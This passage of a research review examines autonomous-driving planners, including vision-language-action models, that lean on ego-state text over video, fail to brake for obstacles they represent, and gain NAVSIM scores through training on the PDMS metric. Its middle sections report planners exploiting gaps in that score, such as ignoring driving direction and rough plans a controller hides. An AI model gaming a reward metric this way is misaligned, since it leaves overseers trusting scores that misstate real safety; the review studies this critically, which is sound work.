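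The video contained the information, since older software could recover it. Visual odometry, which estimates a camera's movement by tracking points between frames, scored 63.8% on the six question types it could answer. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.6%, GPT-5.1 55.1% and Qwen3-VL 52.3%. Training on driving didn't help much. Impromptu-VLA, the model that He and colleagues tested, scored 37.8% on all the questions from video alone and 52.1% when it also got the motion summary.

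Schäfer and colleagues test whether models understand motion. A low score doesn't imply bad driving, because a car can read its speed from a sensor. But it suggests why training would lead a model to rely on the text, which, unlike the video, gives the car's motion in a form the model can use.

### Obstacles that the model represents but doesn't avoid

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tried to distinguish hazards that a model fails to represent from hazards that it represents but doesn't act on. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA that writes out its reasoning and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In CARLA, they built pairs of scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. They sampled six paths per scene, and 58.1% of the paths ran into the obstacle.

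A simple classifier trained on the model's internal image representation could tell almost perfectly whether the obstacle was there, with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the model's planned path hit it. At 8 m, most of the planned paths braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

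The model's reasoning had little effect on its braking. Turning a stopped car sideways across the lane raised the share of written reasoning that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. The turned car also looks different, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. In tests on real recordings, removing only the car's motion history changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking only the cameras. This imbalance was specific to speed, and the cameras had much more influence on steering, which is one of the clearer signs that such a model uses them.

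The failure persisted in closed loop, where the model could replan as it got closer. In a simulator built from real recordings, a car ahead either drove on or stopped. In the 24 scenes where the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car, it slowed by about 2 m/s and hit the car in 13. It never hit the other car when that car drove on.

#### Whether the model can brake

A network that had never learned to produce a braking path would fail in the same way. To rule this out, Cercola and colleagues left the network unchanged and altered how it generates a path. Alpamayo-1.5 refines random noise into a path in steps, and at each step they pushed the path away from any point beyond a safe stopping distance. When they gave this method the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining hits were at 8 m, where a large obstacle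 leaves no room to stop, so some of the original hits were unavoidable. In the closed-loop test, collisions fell from 13 to zero.

The model can therefore produce a braking path. The correction was an artificial remedy in this test, because the researchers supplied the obstacle's position and kept it on throughout. They also tried a version that estimated the position from the model's own image representation. At six new CARLA sites, this version cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7% without shortening paths on empty roads.

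That version did not transfer to the simulator built from real recordings. Even after refitting, it distinguished a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. The evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 represents the hazard is therefore strong for an obstacle on an empty CARLA road but weaker for a car ahead that has just stopped. The model may represent that car but not that it has stopped, which would be consistent with the trouble other models had with motion in video.

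Senna, a model that chooses a driving action in words, failed in a similar way. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases with a stopped vehicle ahead and in 12% of cases without one, even though it often mentioned the vehicle in its output.

### High NAVSIM scores without seeing the traffic

Recorded drives rarely test for this kind of failure, because human drivers seldom end up having to brake for a stationary obstacle. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes where the driver had to do so. NAVSIM removes the easiest moments, but *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) shows that the remaining scenes also require little reaction to traffic.

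The researchers started from DrivoR, a camera planner without a language model, and replaced its camera images of the test scene with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. These features contain information about the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not about the cars there now. The researchers retrained the planner on this input and called it MemoryDrivoR. All the planners below also receive the ego state.

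| Planner | View of the scene | No collision | Progress | PDMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrivoR | Current images | 99.0 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| MemoryDrivoR | Features from earlier drives | 98.3 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| ReCogDrive (VLA) | Current images | 97.9 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| AutoVLA (VLA) | Current images | 98.4 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| DrivoR without cameras | None | 96.1 | 62.8 | 72.9 |

Cameras add 21 points to DrivoR's score, and features from earlier drives recover 18 of them, so most of the cameras' contribution is knowledge of the road. MemoryDrivoR avoids collisions partly by driving more slowly where traffic is usually dense, which lowers its score little over four seconds. When it stops at a red light, the ego state usually shows that the human driver had already begun to brake.

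MemoryDrivoR is a test instrument. It needs earlier recordings of the same streets and the car's exact position, which NAVSIM doesn't provide and the researchers added. Its score shows that a planner can score about as well as AutoVLA or ReCogDrive without seeing traffic, but not that either of them ignores it. The result was similar on NAVSIM version 2, despite its reactive traffic and shifted starting positions.

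On Bench2Drive and on RealEngine, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, MemoryDrivoR fell much further behind the camera planner. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to closed-loop driving and harder scenarios. Bench2Drive's routes are also longer, and the car's motion at the start does little to predict what it will have to do later.

### Attempts to reduce the reliance on ego state

One approach is to change the training. OmniDrive, a driving model trained with counterfactual reasoning partly to make it less dependent on the ego state, scored 92.96 in Song and colleagues' open-loop test with the text about the car and 57.32 without it, as steep a fall as the ordinary model's. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and the full model's scores dropped slightly. But 90% of the reward was for matching the recorded positions and speeds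 and the rest was for using the right format, so a model could earn all of it without basing its path on its reasoning.

Another approach is to withhold the ego state. VaVAM predicts a path from video alone, and on a set of recorded scenes its planned paths hit obstacles much less often than Alpamayo-1.5's. In closed loop on the same scenes, however, it collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5 and left the road in most runs. When Cercola and colleagues fed it the same frame repeatedly, its planned paths hit no obstacles, but only because they became too short to reach any.

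AdaptiveAD, by Tang and colleagues, has the same aim but uses no language model. It merges two separate plans and improves on VAD, the planner it extends, in both open-loop and closed-loop evaluation.

| Test | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes L2 error on straight roads (m) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| nuScenes L2 error on turns (m) | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| NAVSIM PDMS | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| NAVSIM PDMS with the speed input set to zero | 51.5 | 61.4 |
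| Bench2Drive success rate (%) | 16.91 | 19.23 |

AdaptiveAD's closed-loop gain is small. It succeeds on about five more of the 220 routes, and its 5-point lead in driving score is no larger than the variation between runs of one planner. On NAVSIM, as on nuScenes, a false speed of zero hurts AdaptiveAD almost as much as it hurts VAD, lowering PDMS by 29% for AdaptiveAD and 37% for VAD.

Tang and colleagues also added the parts of their design one at a time. Splitting the planner in two raised the L2 error from 0.57 to 0.62 m and cut the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%. The finished planner's lower L2 error came from parts added later, such as training it to predict a consistent map along its planned path. They ran this comparison only on nuScenes, so it is unclear which parts, if any, made the car drive better.

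## Planners trained on the NAVSIM score itself, 2025–2026

Many of the planners near the top of NAVSIM's rankings now learn from PDMS, the score used to rank them, as well as from recorded human drives. They do so because imitation training rewards a plan for staying close to one human's path, while PDMS grades its safety and progress. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch between training and evaluation. Training on the score removes this mismatch.

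The danger is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. A call centre that pays its staff for short calls will get them whether or not the callers' problems are solved. PDMS ranked eight camera planners much as Bench2Drive did, and that sample already included Hydra-MDP, a planner trained on PDMS. But a score that ranks existing planners well can still be a poor guide to what happens when a team works to raise one planner's score.

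### Predicting, rewarding and searching

A car can't compute its own PDMS on the road, because the score depends on where other road users will be over the next four seconds. Teams have found three ways to work around this.

Hydra-MDP and GTRS choose from a fixed list of paths. For each training scene, the scoring software grades the paths on the list, and the network learns to predict those grades from the sensor data. When driving, it picks the path with the best predicted grade. PDM-Closed also graded its own proposals on nuPlan, but it simulated them instead of using a network to predict their grades. Lu and colleagues list a PDMS of 83.0 for a basic Hydra-MDP with 8,192 paths and 86.5 for a refined one.

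ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive v2 use reinforcement learning to fine-tune a planner that already imitates human drivers. The planner proposes several plans for a recorded scene, the scoring software grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely.

TOAD leaves the network unchanged and searches for a better path each time it plans. It starts from the 64 candidate paths of DrivoR, a camera planner that also predicts the grades of its candidates, and adds 64 random variations. It then draws 64 new paths, keeps the 8 with the highest predicted score, draws the next 64 around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The search penalizes discomfort and straying too far from a reference path. TOAD uses the result only if its predicted score beats that of the best original candidate.

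### How differences between plans disappear from the score

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues, from the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs, examined whether such gains reflect better driving. They ran released planners before and after optimisation, without retraining them, and divided the scoring process into four steps:

1. **Execution.** A simulated controller drives the car along the plan.
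2. **Measurement.** The software measures the resulting motion, such as its highest jerk.
3. **Grading.** Each measurement becomes a grade between 0 and 1.
4. **Combination.** The PDMS formula combines the grades into one score.

If D is a measurement, c = h(D) its grade and S the final score, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in D:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial D}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial c}\times h'(D).$$

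A planner can get worse without losing points if the formula leaves out the grade, which makes ∂S/∂c zero, or if the grade stays at 1 for every value within some limit, which makes h′(D) zero. The same can happen if a controller smooths away the difference between two plans before the software measures anything.

### Driving against the traffic

The PDMS formula gives no weight to driving direction. To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues paired paths that follow the correct lane with copies shifted sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m at the same speed. They kept the pairs in which both paths avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on the road, covered nearly the same distance, and got the same grades for comfort and time to collision. This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes in navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult moments.

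The shifted cars drove an average of 8.80 m against the traffic. Their average PDMS differed from that of the correct paths by about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers made driving direction a penalty factor, as version 2 of NAVSIM does, the average difference grew to 0.80.

The first result follows almost directly from the formula, so it doesn't show whether real planners exploit the gap, but some do, slightly. The direction grade of ReCogDrive's 2-billion-weight version fell from 0.980 to 0.967 after reinforcement learning. In TOAD's search on navhard, one round raised the true PDMS of the path with the highest predicted score by 0.008 and lowered its direction grade from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's penalties limited the drop, and the path it chose had a grade of 0.93.

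TOAD also has a version for NAVSIM version 2, where the target includes driving direction. Searching with that version left the direction grade slightly higher (0.9944 against 0.9933 on the recorded moments). This is consistent with the missing term having caused the drop, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

### Comfort limits that plans rarely reach

The comfort grade is pass or fail, and Zhu and colleagues found that only 410 of 291,504 graded plans (0.14%) failed. One of the grade's six checks can never fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. On navhard, the human drives and both versions of DiffusionDrive reached, on average, only about a third of the limit they came closest to breaking. A planner can therefore drive considerably more roughly and still pass.

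To measure roughness in the plan itself, the researchers used heading jitter:

$$\text{jitter}=\sum_{i=2}^{7}\left|\theta_{i+1}-2\theta_i+\theta_{i-1}\right|,$$

where θ_i is the direction of travel in the *i*-th half-second of the four-second plan. A steady curve has a jitter of 0 however tight it is. If a plan at 10 m/s moves half a metre to the left in one half-second, half a metre back in the next, and so on, its direction alternates between about +0.1 and −0.1 radians and its jitter is 2.4.

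DiffusionDrive v2 chooses from 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of the 450 navhard scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, and the average tie included about 147 paths. Heading jitter among the tied paths ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, so the score did not distinguish steady paths from ones that weave sharply.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comfort grade with three gradual ones, DiffusionDrive v2 still ranked above version 1 and kept between 65% and 98% of its lead. Like the original grade, the new ones describe the car's motion after the controller has followed the plan.

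### What the controller smooths out

Reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². The simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s², because the controller does not reproduce every abrupt change in a plan.

The researchers then edited plans to see how much the score would change. They replaced each waypoint of DiffusionDrive v2, except the first and last, with the average of itself and its two neighbours, which moved some waypoints by about 40 cm. This removed 70% of the heading jitter on navhard and 74% on a second set of difficult scenes, but the average PDMS changed by less than 0.01 on both. They also smoothed the timing of plans by Qwen-Drive, a driving model with 4 billion weights, without changing the path or its length. The largest rate of speed change fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and PDMS changed by 0.0002.

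None of this harms a passenger if the car's controller really does smooth the plan. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and controller working well together isn't a benchmark failure. The question is whether the gains remain with a different controller.

### Planners before and after optimisation

These results are on navtest, with EPDMS computed without the second stage. The lane-keeping grade is 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for two seconds, not counting junctions.

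| Planner | What changed | PDMS | EPDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive-2B | Reinforcement learning | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.842 → 0.859 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | Reinforcement learning | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
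| DiffusionDrive | Version 1 to version 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.852 → 0.855 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | Reinforcement learning | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | Learning to predict the score | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.876 → 0.879 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | Search | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.893 → 0.890 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

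PDMS rises in every row, although TOAD's gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Lane keeping gets worse in every row except NoRD's. Heading jitter more than doubles for both sizes of ReCogDrive and for DiffusionDrive, but hardly changes for GTRS-Dense and falls for NoRD and TOAD.

Qwen-Drive's small rise in jitter is a little misleading, because the speed in its plans became less smooth. The average peak braking in its plans rose from 0.66 to 1.88 m/s², compared with 0.43 for the human drives, while the simulated car's peak braking rose only from 0.41 to 0.53.

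NoRD, a vision-language-action model that writes out no reasoning, is the main counterexample. Like ReCogDrive, it was trained with PDMS as the reward, but most of its measures improved together. It started from a much lower score, so it had more obvious faults to correct. It also builds its plans from a fixed set of movements taken from human driving, which may have kept them smooth.

NoRD's progress grade also needs some interpretation, because PDMS counts progress as zero when a plan causes a collision or leaves the road. The reported average is therefore

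average progress = (share of plans that pass both checks) × (average progress of those plans).

NoRD's progress grade rose from 0.817 × 0.846 = 0.69 to 0.923 × 0.847 = 0.78, even though its plans became slightly slower and 66 cm shorter on average. The improvement is real, but it came from more of the plans staying safe.

Some of the gains are smaller on EPDMS, a broader score than PDMS. ReCogDrive-2B gained 0.042 on PDMS but only 0.019 on EPDMS, and DiffusionDrive's gain on EPDMS could be chance. Zhu and colleagues also ran four of the pairs through the full two-stage test on navhard, where each planner plans again from shifted positions. ReCogDrive-2B went from 0.278 to 0.270, ReCogDrive-8B from 0.263 to 0.255 and Qwen-Drive from 0.303 to 0.306, none of them a clear change. On the same 450 recorded moments, these three had gained 0.063 to 0.105 on version 1 of the score. NoRD kept its gain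 in the two-stage test, rising from 0.178 to 0.257.

The three planners without a gain still stayed on the road more often and made more progress. They lost points on extended comfort, which compares the motion from successive plans. ReCogDrive-2B's first-stage score on this measure fell from 0.764 to 0.329. The planners also saw rendered images in both stages, which may explain some of the missing gain.

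### The same planners with and without a controller

Zhu and colleagues then tested five pairs of planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They chose 288 scenes because another planner had failed on them. Each drive lasted four seconds, the planner replanned every half-second, and other road users repeated their recorded movements.

They moved the car in two ways. With playback, which WorldEngine's released software uses, the car jumps every half-second to the position and speed in the plan. In the other condition, NAVSIM's controller and bicycle model followed the plan. Everything else was the same, and each planner's first plan in a scene was identical in both conditions. These are the average PDMS values before and after optimisation:

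| Planner | With NAVSIM's controller | With playback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

After reinforcement learning, all five planners improve with the controller. With playback, NoRD and TOAD still improve, but both ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive become much worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that NoRD's fixed set of movements and TOAD's penalties may explain why those two still improve, but they did not test this. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

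The large difference appears when the planner has to replan from the speed that its last plan produced. When Qwen-Drive carried out its first plan to the end without replanning, the choice between controller and playback changed the trained version's score by only 0.005, so rough plans alone do not explain the difference.

Suppose a plan calls for 7 m/s after half a second and 6 m/s after a full second. Playback sets the car to 7 m/s at the half-second mark. Starting from that speed, the planner makes a new plan that calls for 9 m/s at the one-second mark instead of 6. The car never reaches the part of each plan where it would slow down, because a new plan replaces it first. In an earlier playback run, 83% of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans slowed down between the half-second and one-second marks. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan called for a higher speed than the previous plan had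 set for the same moment. Before reinforcement learning, this happened in one scene. In one failure that the researchers selected, the car went from 5 to 17 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction.

With the controller, these upward revisions averaged 0.58 m/s instead of 2.17 m/s. The controller probably damps the cycle because it doesn't bring the car fully up to each planned speed. The researchers haven't isolated which part of its smoothing has this effect.

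### The case for training on the score

Playback is the less realistic method, because real cars have controllers and can't jump to a planned speed. The comparison with the controller is therefore a fair argument that score-trained planners do drive better. For all five planners, the optimised version with the controller also scored higher than the original with either method, so the gain didn't come only from the controller lowering the originals' scores.

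The improvement came mostly from staying on the road. With the controller, ReCogDrive-2B's drivable-area grade rose from 0.66 to 0.91 and Qwen-Drive's from 0.77 to 0.91. Collision grades barely changed. The largest rise was from 0.95 to 0.98, and one grade fell slightly. The direction grade, which PDMS doesn't count, stayed level or rose for all five planners. This makes it less likely that they had learned to drive on the wrong side of the road.

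This evidence is limited. The test still uses PDMS as its score and the same controller that followed the plans when PDMS was the reward. A real car's controller would differ, and the playback results show that such a difference can matter a great deal for some planners. The drives were also short, and other road users could not react.

Plan-R1 takes nuPlan's object data as input and builds each plan by choosing from a set of 1,024 short movements. It learned first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with a reward close to nuPlan's closed-loop score but with different weights. Zhu and colleagues tested the planner before and after reinforcement learning on longer drives, the 15-second scenarios of Val14.

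| Measure | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-loop score | 85.5 → 88.9 | 81.0 → 87.7 |
| Drivable area | 0.942 → 0.984 | 0.948 → 0.981 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.956 → 0.953 | 0.934 → 0.944 |
| Progress | 0.908 → 0.923 | 0.851 → 0.895 |
| Comfort | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.996 → 0.987 |
| Peak forward jerk (m/s³) | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 1.05 |
| Heading jitter of the plans | 1.78 → 1.55 | 1.44 → 0.90 |

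The score rose in both kinds of traffic, and successive plans agreed more closely. As with the NAVSIM planners, the gain came largely from staying on the road, and neither change in collisions was clearly more than chance. Peak jerk rose by about 18% and 24% in the two kinds of traffic, but the comfort grade hardly changed. The trained planner's peak jerk was still only about a quarter of the 4.13 m/s³ limit, and few passengers would object to it.

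Plan-R1's reward left out nuPlan's penalties for driving against traffic and for making almost no progress. The grade for making progress improved anyway, while the direction grade fell by 0.009 and 0.005, too little to rule out chance. A quality the reward omits can therefore still improve if it tends to occur alongside the qualities the reward includes.

### CLOVER

The planner CLOVER shows how a team can train on PDMS without a collapse, and the drawbacks of doing so. One network, the generator, proposes 64 paths, and another, the scorer, predicts each path's grades. The "closed-loop" in CLOVER's full name refers to feedback between these two networks. The planner never drove, and all the feedback came from recorded scenes.

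Ang and colleagues train the planner in two stages. In the first, they give the generator other paths to aim for besides the human's. Their software builds paths with different speeds and lane positions, grades them with the real PDMS software, and keeps a varied selection of the good ones. The generator learns to have at least one proposal near each. The second stage alternates between training the scorer to predict the true grades of the generator's current proposals and training the generator to move towards proposals that the scorer rates highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it was.

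The planner's PDMS was 93.7 with imitation of one path, 94.1 after the first stage and 94.5 after both. The recorded human drive scores 94.8. When the team updated the generator and scorer without alternating, PDMS fell below 10, lower than the roughly 21 scored by holding a constant speed and heading. Ang and colleagues attribute this to the instability of training against an imperfect scorer that keeps changing. The collapse looks like an extreme case of Goodhart's law, in which the target was a network's estimate of PDMS instead of PDMS itself.

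They also derive a condition for when an imperfect scorer can still help. Let p be the share of the generator's proposals that are truly good, and suppose that this share is higher by ξ among the proposals the scorer selects. If an update moves the generator a fraction α of the way towards the selected proposals, with an error of at most η, the new share is at least

$$p+\alpha\,\xi-\eta .$$

The scorer only has to pick a group of paths that is better than average, so it can be wrong about some of them. In the reported data, 35% of all proposals had a perfect PDMS, against 70% of those with a predicted score of 0.95 or more, so ξ was about 0.34. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the share of perfect proposals would grow by at least 2.4 percentage points per update. Because "good" here means a high PDMS, the argument doesn't guarantee any improvement in qualities that PDMS leaves out.

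On the version 2 formula, CLOVER scored 35.0 for extended comfort, compared with 77.6 for an imitation planner of the same design. When many good and varied proposals are almost tied, the scorer's choice can jump from one to another between moments. Favouring proposals close to the imitation planner's path raised the comfort score to 75.5 and EPDMS from 89.3 to 90.4.

On navhard, CLOVER and DrivoR both score 48.3 in the team's comparison, although CLOVER leads by 0.8 points on PDMS. CLOVER stays on the road more in the first stage and makes more progress in both stages, but its extended comfort score is 17 to 19 points lower.

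### BADAS-3.0

Some teams add a part to their planner only for this benchmark. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) presents a model with 1 billion weights that proposes six paths from two seconds of video from one front camera. The model already has a selector, trained to avoid collisions, that chooses among the six. For NAVSIM, the team trained another selector, which they say is "used for this benchmark alone", to predict PDMS.

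They also adjusted the model to NAVSIM's recordings with six numbers that scale and shift its accelerations and turns, fitted to human drives in 4,000 training scenes. Always choosing the best of the six paths would have scored only 86.4 before this step and 95.7 after it. The selector's actual choices scored 89.0 after the adjustment. Further training on NAVSIM data raised this to 90.0, and reinforcement learning with PDMS as the reward raised it to 91.1. Much of the planner's standing on NAVSIM thus comes from fitting it to the benchmark, which is legitimate but means that 91.1 describes the general model poorly.

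The same paper has some of the most worrying results for PDMS training, though they concern other teams' planners. Goldshmidt and colleagues built two tests of imminent collisions. One recreates 356 situations from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, in CARLA. The other uses dashcam recordings of 100 real collisions and near-misses. Most scenarios have a twin without the hazard. A planner passes a pair if it avoids the collision and doesn't raise a false alarm by braking hard or swerving in the twin. The team tested Qwen-Drive and SimWAM, a planner built on a video model, before and after reinforcement learning.

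| Planner | PDMS | False alarms, Euro NCAP (%) | False alarms, dashcam (%) | Dashcam pairs passed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Drive, imitation | 88.2 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 29.8 | 73.0 | 6.7 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 16.3 | 85.4 | 1.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 31.5 | 92.1 | 0.0 |

After the training, both planners scored higher on PDMS but raised more false alarms, and neither passed more dashcam pairs. Before and after the training, neither passed any Euro NCAP pair at the last moment when braking could still have prevented the crash. The false alarms are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning made Qwen-Drive's planned speeds much rougher. These tests check the plan directly, so a sharp dip in planned speed can count as hard braking, even though a car with a good controller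 might smooth it out.

The team designed both tests, and its own planner came first in them. The other planners were also using unfamiliar cameras, and they did so badly before reinforcement learning that it could hardly make them worse at avoiding collisions. The safety results for BADAS-3.0 come from the standard model. The team doesn't report how the version with a PDMS of 91.1 does on the same tests, so it's unclear whether training on the score had the same effect on its own planner.
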